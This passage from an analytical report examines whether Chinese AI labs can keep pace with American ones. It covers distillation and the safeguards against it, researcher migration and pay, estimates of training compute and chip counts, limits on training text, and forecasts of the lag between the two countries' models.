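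A lab also has to do its own RL. Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites on this point, argues that large-scale trial and error is how models develop reasoning that works in many environments. Training on Claude's answers can give a model a good start, but the lab still needs the tasks, sandboxes and chips to run millions of attempts. DeepSeek invested in hundreds of thousands of sandboxes for V4, which would make little sense if copying were enough.

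A lab can't distil a model it can't query, so Anthropic's delay in offering the public anything like Mythos Preview held back imitation as well as use. That protection weakens once a related model is on sale. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that labs that rely too much on distillation may, in the long term, do less original research and come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

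### Restrictions in late 2026

So far, most direct restrictions on distillation have come from American companies. Anthropic has added systems that look for suspicious patterns of use, tightened identity checks and begun sharing information with other labs and cloud providers. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

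The US government has mainly encouraged this work. According to Fudan University, the White House memo of April 2026 calls for companies and agencies to share information and coordinate their defences, and proposes exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. That month, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Just Security has published a proposal to use trade blacklists and financial sanctions, on the grounds that technical defences alone hadn't changed the Chinese companies' behaviour.

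By November there were signs that the defences had begun to work. Zhipu missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person thought the new rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing base of 750 billion parameters.

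Moonshot has also slowed down, according to a person familiar with the company. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company turned to Google's and Meta's newest models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to distil. Its larger worry is compute. Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad, and if it lost them all, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027.

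These reports rest on anonymous sources, and neither company had commented. GLM-5.5 is four times the size of Zhipu's previous base model, so ordinary technical problems could have delayed it. The rule on rented chips is unlikely to be why Zhipu missed its November target, since it took effect only on the 19th. But it will make the effect of the safeguards hard to isolate. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the reason may be that labs lost access to rival models' answers, to chips or to both.

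Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta suggests that safeguards at two companies mostly push labs towards other companies' models. Even if every American lab blocked distillation, Chinese labs could learn from one another. CNAS warns that once one of them has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can distil from its model. If that model's weights are open, they can run it on their own chips and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token.

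## Chinese AI talent and what it can make up for

If American labs block distillation, Chinese labs will have to rely more on their own researchers. China trains more AI researchers than any other country, but to build a frontier model, a lab also needs a few people who can choose the model's design, decide which experiments justify the chips they use and keep hundreds of colleagues working towards one training run. Part of what these people know, such as a sense of which methods will still work when the model is a hundred times bigger, comes only from running large experiments. A shortage of chips therefore limits how much of this experience a lab's staff can get.

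### Where the top researchers work

Most figures on AI talent come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the think tank MacroPolo, uses a random sample of 186 papers from the 2022 conference and data on the education and employers of their 867 authors. It treats the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for nationality. MacroPolo had earlier done the same for 675 authors from the 2019 conference. The think tank has since closed, but The Economist applied its method to 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference.

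The table combines the three samples. The 2019 and 2022 figures for where authors worked come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang's 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
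| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Chinese graduates who stayed in China | about 33% | 58% | 68% |

China's rise from 11% to 37% is far too large to be a sampling error, but its 5-point lead over the United States in 2025 may be one. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 points for 186 papers. For 600 papers, it would be about 4 points on each country's share.

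More importantly, NeurIPS papers are a poor measure of who can build a frontier model. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, as The Economist points out, while many of America's best researchers work in labs that publish little. China's researchers are also younger. The data firm Digital Science counts more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, but 47% of those in China are still students, compared with about 30% in the West.

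### Who stays in America and who goes home

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior AI jobs at technology giants and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then started Moonshot in 2023. If he had not returned, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would probably not exist. The number of researchers who leave a country is therefore a poor measure of how much it loses.

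Everyone in the sample had reached America by 2019, so it can't show what younger researchers are doing. The Economist's figures suggest that more of them go home. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Researchers the magazine interviewed mentioned a strong job market, interesting work and family, although some thought America still had the better research environment.

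### The people behind DeepSeek's papers

The most detailed study of a single lab is Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford. They took the 223 people credited in DeepSeek's first five main papers, from January 2024 to early 2025, and looked them up in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They found past employers or universities for 201 of them:

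- 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions;
- 49 (24%) had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year;
- 171 were at Chinese institutions in 2025, and 15 were at American ones.

In June 2026 the same researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution that added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had grown to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had never been at an institution outside China.

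Both studies rely on OpenAlex to match papers to the right people, which is hard when many researchers share the same romanized Chinese name. Some results look wrong. The 2025 study shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although his known career is entirely in China. It also places one of R1's main developers at the British arm of a drug-research company. Such errors tend to add foreign institutions to Chinese careers, so the share who never left is probably higher than 55%. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree.

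Zegart and Johnston also dispute the popular idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. DeepSeek's authors had a median of 249 citations each, not far below the median of 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. The same matching errors can inflate these counts by crediting one person with other people's papers. Citations also don't measure experience with large training runs.

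The two authors conclude that America trains Chinese researchers but fails to keep them, while Carnegie found that 87% stayed. The findings differ because the studies looked at different groups. Most people who work for DeepSeek have chosen to live in China, so a study of DeepSeek's authors leaves out the Chinese graduates of American universities who went to OpenAI or Google. The DeepSeek study shows that a lab can come close to the frontier with mostly home-trained staff, but it can't measure how many researchers America loses.

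### Pay and departures

DeepSeek's author lists also show how few people carry the main responsibility. R1 had 194 named contributors, and the company called 18 of them core contributors. An earlier coding model had only four core contributors, all of whom were among those 18. The Hoover update found 31 people listed as authors on all seven papers.

One of the four, Guo Daya, left for ByteDance in 2026. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a Chinese report that Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. According to Yicai Global (2026), a vice-president at a ByteDance subsidiary denied the figure and said everyone hired by Seed gets the same mix of cash and options.

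DeepSeek marked ten of the nearly 300 research and engineering contributors to V4 as having left. At least five important researchers, who had worked on base models, reasoning and image understanding, had left since mid-2025, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* names their new employers as Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, which are all Chinese, so their experience stayed in China.

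American labs pay ordinary researchers more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It says American pay is about twice as high even after adjusting for purchasing power. But its dollar figures for DeepSeek match the market exchange rate, and prices in China are roughly half of American ones, so a full adjustment would probably remove most of the difference. The unadjusted gap still matters to researchers who plan to buy a house in California or support a family abroad.

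### Visas and exit permits

Both governments have made it harder for researchers to move. The United States began tightening restrictions on student visas in 2018, and several prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed after causing wide alarm. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China. ICAS's *Coming Home* cites a survey of 1,304 American-based scientists of Chinese descent, in which 61% said they had considered leaving. Carnegie's 87% suggests that far fewer actually leave.

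*Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) argues that openness has been America's main advantage in research and that these policies are eroding it. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes risk-based checks on individual researchers so that American labs can keep hiring from abroad.

China now restricts foreign travel by some of its AI talent. In May 2026 it emerged that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to travel abroad, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. On 15 September, Beijing brought in rules that allow exit bans on people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, The New Indian Express reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). By late September,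 the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for a short holiday (吳, 2026).

These rules keep experienced people in China, but they may also discourage others from coming back. Someone in Yang's position in 2023 would now have to consider that if they returned and succeeded, they might need permission for every trip abroad. Both countries may lose mainly knowledge that nobody writes down. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research institute RSIS, said in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that this "tacit layer" is what stops moving.

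### The argument that talent can replace compute

Labs use much of their compute for experiments, and many experiments fail. A researcher with good judgement can save compute by skipping those likely to fail. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team made a similar claim when their technical leader, Lin Junyang, resigned in March 2026. KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports that they credited Lin's leadership with much of what they had achieved with fewer resources than some competitors. They said this within hours of losing a leader they admired, so it is weak evidence of how much compute good judgement can save.

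That judgement would have to be much better than an American lab's to make up for running far fewer experiments. Suppose one in ten of an American lab's experiments leads to an improvement. A Chinese lab that can run only a tenth as many would need every one to succeed to find as many improvements. To make up only the factor of 3.5 that a five-month lag leaves unexplained, about one in three would have to succeed. That is possible, but labs rarely publish their failures, so outsiders can't compare success rates.

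The argument also relies on the number of Chinese labs. If each of five independent labs has a 10% chance of finding a particular improvement, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Gul thinks this variety makes China harder to beat, since other companies can still compete if one makes a mistake. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, has a capable team. It released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, and within the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter.

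But five separate labs are better than one large lab with five teams only if they think differently enough to try different things. Separate labs also have to split the available chips, and each has to train its own base model.

Open publication is supposed to solve part of this problem by letting every lab use what the others find. Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Zhipu and others had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which limits how much earlier text a model has to process. Researchers who change jobs also spread the details that papers leave out.

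Even perfect sharing wouldn't close the compute gap. The five largest Chinese developers together have a little over a third as much compute as OpenAI, and without ByteDance, which shares the least, the other four have a sixth as much. American labs can also read the Chinese papers.

### American labs have strong researchers too

Talent can offset a shortage of chips only if Chinese labs have better researchers than their rivals, or use them better. Epoch AI thinks the richest American labs probably have the best researchers. Many of those researchers come from China. About 35% of the 2025 NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and as many earned theirs in America. The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5, including managers and marketing staff, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. When Meta set up its superintelligence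 lab in 2025, half of the lab's researchers were from China, according to a leaked list.

Relative to its chips, DeepSeek doesn't seem to be short of people. It has about 120 B300 equivalents for each contributor to V4, while OpenAI has about 3,700 for each GPT-5 contributor in The Economist's count. The comparison is rough because the two lists cover different kinds of staff and the chip figures are for a later date, but no plausible correction would remove a thirtyfold difference.

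Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas are good. Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI, which both had plenty of compute, developed the transformer (the design behind modern language models), scaling laws (formulas that predict how models improve with size) and reasoning models. Some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so a lab limited to small tests can underestimate them. Epoch's examples don't prove that compute produced the ideas, though, because strong researchers also prefer to work where there are many chips.

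Talented researchers produced the efficient designs of V3 and Kimi K3, so crediting both the designs and the researchers with the same part of the short lag would count talent twice.

### If DeepSeek and OpenAI exchanged staff

Suppose DeepSeek and OpenAI swapped their entire research staff for a year. Each team would take its code, data and memory of past experiments, but the chips and customers would stay where they are. DeepSeek's team would then have about fifty times as much compute as before, and OpenAI's team would have about a fiftieth as much.

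OpenAI's team would probably start well because it knows unpublished methods and remembers which large experiments failed. Its first model might be better than anything DeepSeek had trained on those chips. But that knowledge would become less useful as other labs improved their methods, and with so few chips the team could test few new ideas at scale.

DeepSeek's old team would probably have the better model after a year, though it would lose time at first. It trained V3 on 2,048 chips and would have to learn to run far larger jobs, while much of its new compute would go to serving ChatGPT's users. It would also gain less from distillation as it approached the frontier. But at the growth rates used earlier to predict the lag, fifty times as much compute equals about 19 months of progress. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by eight months on CAISI's estimate, the longest one, so the team would need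 less than half of that gain to match what OpenAI's staff would have built on the same chips.

xAI's history supports this guess. The company was founded only in 2023, but by July 2025 it had trained Grok 4, one of the strongest models of its time, with an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so chips seem to have made up for weaker methods.

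The best evidence against this guess is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took far more training compute than DeepSeek-V3 and was still the weaker model. More chips alone would not make every team competitive. The guess depends on DeepSeek's staff having already built a near-frontier model, something most of the thousands of Chinese authors at NeurIPS have never had the chance to try.

Guo Daya's move from DeepSeek to ByteDance's Seed team is a small example of the trade-off between talent and compute, since ByteDance has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. If Seed's reasoning models now improve faster than DeepSeek's, the extra chips will be one possible reason. But Guo is one researcher among hundreds, and Seed already had more chips before Guo arrived.

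## Whether the next generation of pre-training needs tens of thousands of chips

Ten times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro is about 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take more than 30,000 H100s three months. Several Chinese labs have at least that much computing power. But they also need their chips to serve customers, run experiments and do reinforcement learning, so the hard part is freeing enough of them for one run.

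### From FLOP to chips

The number of chips depends on the size of the run, the speed of each chip and the time available:

chips = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × time)

Utilization is the share of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the H100's rated speed as about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,500 H100s to finish in 90 days.

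The table shows how the number changes with newer chips, 8-bit arithmetic and a longer run, all at 40% utilization.

| Size of run | H100s, 90 days | B300s, 90 days | B300s with 8-bit arithmetic, 90 days | H100s, 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 1,300 | 650 | 870 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 13,000 | 6,500 | 8,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 130,000 | 65,000 | 87,000 |

The 8-bit column is a best case. DeepSeek-V3's training run used 8-bit arithmetic heavily and was still slightly slower than the 16-bit speed assumed here for the H100.

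Running for longer is the simplest way to manage with fewer chips. Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But they can't keep getting longer, because a run that starts earlier has to use older methods. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year. A run that lasts t years has to start t years before that date, with algorithms that are worse by a factor of gᵗ. Its effective compute is proportional to t / gᵗ, which is largest when:

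t = 1 / ln(g)

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the best length for a training run is about 11 months. If the lab's cluster also grows fourfold a year, and a run can use only the chips it started with, the combined growth is twelvefold a year and the best length is about five months. A lab whose chip supply grows slowly therefore has more reason to train for longer. But an 11-month run finishes eight months later than a 90-day run that started on the same day.

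### Where real models fall on the scale

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and V4-Pro's took about 9.7 × 10²⁴. At 40% utilization, V4-Pro's run would need about 3,150 H100s for 90 days, so a cluster of a few thousand chips could still pre-train the strongest DeepSeek model of early 2026.

Moonshot has disclosed that Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but not how many tokens it was trained on. It also hasn't disclosed the number or type of chips, as Tencent Tech's explainer notes. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3's total is between that and V4-Pro's 33 trillion, its pre-training took between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure could be higher, but 10²⁶ FLOP would have required about 160 trillion tokens, five times as many as V4-Pro.

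Even K3 didn't strictly need a large cluster. Tencent Tech calculates that the model's parameters take up 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each, which would fit in the memory of about 70 H100s. Gradients, optimizer states and activations bring the total needed for training to tens of terabytes, which about a thousand chips could hold. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s would have taken between 9 and 20 months to train K3.

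The table's figures for American models are all estimates, and most are speculative. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 cover all training, so pre-training alone took less.

| Model | FLOP | Basis | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Published parameters and tokens | 970 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Published parameters and tokens | 1,070 |
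| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Published parameters and tokens | 3,150 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1–2 × 10²⁵ | Published parameters, assumed tokens | 3,200–6,700 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI estimate | 6,800 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative Epoch AI estimate | 21,500 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2–5 × 10²⁶ | Guess in an online forum | 68,000–171,000 |
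| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative Epoch AI estimate | 163,000 |

The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* infers that Google and Anthropic sized these two models for clusters of 100,000 H100s, which would mean 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. Neither company has confirmed this.

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Extrapolating from past growth, Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. By these estimates, the largest Chinese training runs of 2026 used about as much compute as GPT-4's in 2023, though they produced far better models.

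At least one strong American model was smaller, however. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (correction posted by Willison, 2025). At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the higher estimate for K3.

American models may now be much larger. scaling01 reports a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, and writes that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division are working on models of that size. The training compute depends on how many parameters are active. If a 10-trillion-parameter model had the same active share as K3, about 3.7%, it would use 375 billion parameters per token, and training it on 33 trillion tokens would take 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With an active share of 10%, it would take 2 × 10²⁶. To train such a model in 90 days,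 a Chinese lab would need 24,000 to 64,000 H100s, or roughly 10,000 to 26,000 B300s, and more if it used more text.

### Does pre-training have to keep growing?

Labs that think the next generation of pre-training needs tens of thousands of chips can point first to factual knowledge. DeepSeek conceded in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had used fewer training FLOP. The company planned to fix this with more pre-training. V4-Pro used about three times as much pre-training compute as V3, and according to *DeepSeek-V4*, it greatly narrowed the gap to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests but still trailed it.

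DeepSeek changed the data and the architecture at the same time, so compute may not explain all of the improvement. Comparing V4-Pro with the smaller V4-Flash is cleaner, because DeepSeek trained them by nearly the same method on similar amounts of text. Flash has far less knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller number of parameters. If that's right, a lab could also add knowledge by giving a model more experts, which takes more memory but hardly any more FLOP. But Moonshot found diminishing returns from sparser models in its tests before K2, so this can't replace larger training runs indefinitely.

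Moonshot's technical report on K3 makes a more general argument. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot says open models had advanced quickly for two years through post-training and longer reasoning, while most base models stayed at around a trillion parameters. It argues that if every lab keeps improving post-training on similar base models, their results will converge and the gap to the best closed models will widen. Moonshot had an interest in making this argument, since it was presenting the largest open model yet. Its launch post for *Kimi K3* says Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

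Other Chinese labs have made the same bet. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of K3's launch, and Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion. Models this large need a lot of compute, and these companies have little to spare, so the decision to build them is better evidence of what engineers believe than a paragraph in a technical report.

American labs' experience in 2025, however, suggests that a new generation does not always need more pre-training compute. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend, but OpenAI used less pre-training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and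 regarded this as a disaster. Transformer also notes that Grok 4, which xAI pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

This doesn't mean that larger pre-training had stopped working. In 2025, a dollar spent on RL probably improved models more than a dollar spent on a bigger base model, and smaller models are also cheaper to serve to hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI seems to have returned to larger models since. By scaling01's estimate, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have close to 3 trillion parameters, about twice the likely size of GPT-5.4.

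Chinese labs have also made large improvements without larger pre-training runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 improved on their predecessors with more post-training on the same base. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most tests, although Flash has 13 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion. By the standard formula, Flash's pre-training took about a quarter less compute than V3's. Flash was trained on more than twice as much text, so its better results did not come from better methods alone.

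scaling01 adds that the two clearest accelerations in AI progress since 2021 had nothing to do with model size. One came with reasoning models in late 2024, and the other, which scaling01 considers less certain, with the agents that followed Claude Opus 4.5. Size also doesn't explain much of the current ranking. If scaling01 is right that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, K3 is nearly twice as big, yet the two were close competitors.

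#### The supply of text

A shortage of text could limit pre-training before a shortage of chips does. V4-Pro learned from about 670 tokens for each active parameter. If a lab keeps that proportion as it scales up, parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute:

| Size of run | Active parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (V4-Pro) | 49 billion | 33 trillion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 157 billion | 106 trillion |
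| 10²⁷ FLOP | 498 billion | 335 trillion |

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about a third of that, and a run of 10²⁷ would use all of it. Labs can stretch the supply by repeating good texts, having a model reword them, or adding images and video. They can also use fewer tokens per parameter, though DeepSeek may have chosen a high ratio partly because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to serve.

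The shortage of training text affects the labs with the most compute first. A Chinese lab can go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP largely with text that already exists, while an American lab going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ has to find substitutes or accept a smaller gain from its extra chips. If the substitutes are poor, each additional chip will improve the Chinese lab's models more than the American lab's.

Chinese labs can therefore keep improving their models for a while without larger pre-training runs, but they probably can't match American labs in every area that way, because factual knowledge depends on how much text a model is trained on and how much it can store, and RL works better on a stronger base model. American labs have apparently used runs of 10²⁶ FLOP successfully, so the case for runs of that size is fairly good. It is much weaker for 10²⁷ FLOP, because nobody outside the labs knows how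 much such a run would improve a model or whether there is enough good text for it.

### Do the chips have to stand together?

Labs normally pre-train synchronously: the copies of the model combine their corrections after every step, so the slowest chip or connection sets the pace.

V4-Pro's published settings show how much data has to move. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens, so training on 33 trillion tokens took at least 350,000 steps. If the run lasted 90 days, each step took about 22 seconds. There are two very different kinds of traffic within a step:

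- **Between copies of the model:** the copies exchange one full set of corrections. For 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is 3.2 terabytes.
- **Within each copy:** every token travels to six experts and back in each of 61 layers, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. A token's data consists of 7,168 numbers. At one byte per number, the total for a full batch is about 1,000 terabytes.

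The traffic within copies is about 300 times as large and much more sensitive to delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. If the experts were that far apart, each small piece of the batch would make 244 trips and spend more than a second in transit, while the chips sat idle or processed other pieces. Each copy of the model therefore has to stay in one data centre.

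The copies of the model can be far apart. With half of them in each of two data centres, each site has to send the other 3.2 terabytes every 22 seconds, or about 1.2 terabits a second. Most corrections are ready only towards the end of a step, so the connection should perhaps be ten times as fast to avoid long waits. That is thousands of times the 5 gigabits a second that would have been enough to send new parameters to chips generating RL attempts for R1. But a single modern fibre can carry more than 10 terabits a second, so a company that owns or leases fibre between its data centres can make such a connection. In 2023 Google reported that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way, with whole copies of the model inside each data centre.

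Labs can also synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their results. For V4-Pro, this would cut the traffic between two sites to an average of about 2.3 gigabits a second, which an ordinary connection can handle. DiLoCo worked as well as synchronous training in the original tests, but the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, and V4-Pro has four thousand times as many. The copies also drift further apart when they synchronize less often. Using DiLoCo for a training run that occupies a lab's chips for three months would therefore be risky.

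The speed of connections inside the data centre matters too. DeepSeek's V3 limited each token to four servers to work around slow links. DeepSeek dropped that limit for V4 after redesigning how it divides the work between chips. Moonshot's founders said in November 2025 that the company used H800s connected by InfiniBand, a fast type of network (Zhang, 2025). Tencent Tech thinks Moonshot has thousands of chips of the H800's generation but not the newer Nvidia systems that join 72 chips by fast links. If so, Chinese engineers have already trained a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters without the best networks.

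Larger clusters also break down more often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If failures are independent, a cluster ten times as large would have one roughly every 19 minutes, and after each failure the lab has to restart from its last saved copy. Training also fails for mathematical reasons. DeepSeek's loss suddenly jumped several times during V4's pre-training, and going back to an earlier copy only helped for a while. DeepSeek found that the jumps came from extreme values in the expert layers. It limited those values and, whenever a jump occurred, had the router choose experts using slightly older parameters. It didn't use the older parameters all the time because each step then took about 20% longer.

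A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could be split across three sites with about 11,000 H100s each, instead of using 32,500 in one building, if the sites had very fast connections. Hundreds of small batches of smuggled chips would not work, because many would be too small to hold even one copy of the model. China's domestic sites are still fairly small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

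### What else the chips have to do

DeepSeek is the hardest case, because it has about 35,000 B300 equivalents, the least of the developers with a published estimate. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilization for 90 days, the whole stock could perform:

35,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the run reached 17% of the chips' rated 8-bit speed, as V3's did, the total would fall to about 2.3 × 10²⁶. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, it would be 2.7 × 10²⁶. Each of these totals is more than twenty times the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro, and the highest would match the estimate for Grok 4.

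The next table uses the 16-bit figure to show what share of each developer's compute a single 90-day run would take up.

| Developer | B300 equivalents | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 37% | 370% |
| ByteDance | 350,000 | 4% | 37% |
| OpenAI | 1.8 million | 0.7% | 7% |

On paper, DeepSeek could train a model with ten times V4-Pro's compute and still have most of its chips free. There are several possible reasons it used so much less for V4-Pro. It had fewer chips when it trained the model, and the estimate of its current stock could be too high. The estimate is also in B300 equivalents, while the actual stock includes older and weaker chips that can't all work together in one synchronous run.

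The company also needs chips to serve its users, and their demand is hard to predict. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions after K3's launch because it had run out of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A lab in that position has to choose between using its chips to serve paying customers and using them to train its next model.

Experiments need even more compute than the final run, as Epoch AI found for MiniMax and Zhipu. Labs can't easily skip these experiments before a big run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted by Transformer that a lab wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and expensive run. A mistake wastes more of the lab's compute when the run takes up more of its chips.

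DeepSeek doesn't publish how it divides its compute, but suppose it uses half to serve customers, an eighth to pre-train its next large model, and the rest for experiments and RL. The pre-training run would then get about 4,400 B300 equivalents. In 90 days these would perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.5 times as much as V4-Pro's pre-training took. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly nine months. That is within the 11-month limit calculated earlier, but DeepSeek would have to commit to one design for most of a year while its competitors kept improving theirs.

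Moonshot may be less constrained. The Next Web reports an arrangement under which Alibaba provides it with 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, though their location is unclear. If they are as fast as H100s, the whole cluster could train K3 in two to four weeks and perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just under five months. But Moonshot would need other chips to serve customers and run RL during that time. If the cluster is outside China, the November 2026 rule on remote access is also a problem, because 20,000 H100s are about 26 times the threshold at which an operator needs a license.

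ByteDance is the only Chinese developer for which a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be routine. It could complete one every three months with 4% of its compute. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would also be possible if ByteDance were willing to set aside more than a third of its chips, spread over sites with fast enough connections. OpenAI would need 7% of its chips for the same run, so it could start again if the first attempt failed.

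## Whether the lag will shrink, hold or grow

Over the next two years, the lag will probably remain a matter of months, but it is more likely to grow than to shrink. Forecasters disagree partly because they measure the lag in different ways.

The earlier calculation of the lag gives a way to compare their forecasts. Chinese labs trail by about five months, as they would if they had 3.5 times their actual compute. If that advantage stays the same and effective compute keeps growing twelvefold a year, the lag depends only on the compute gap:

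lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap / 3.5) / ln(12)

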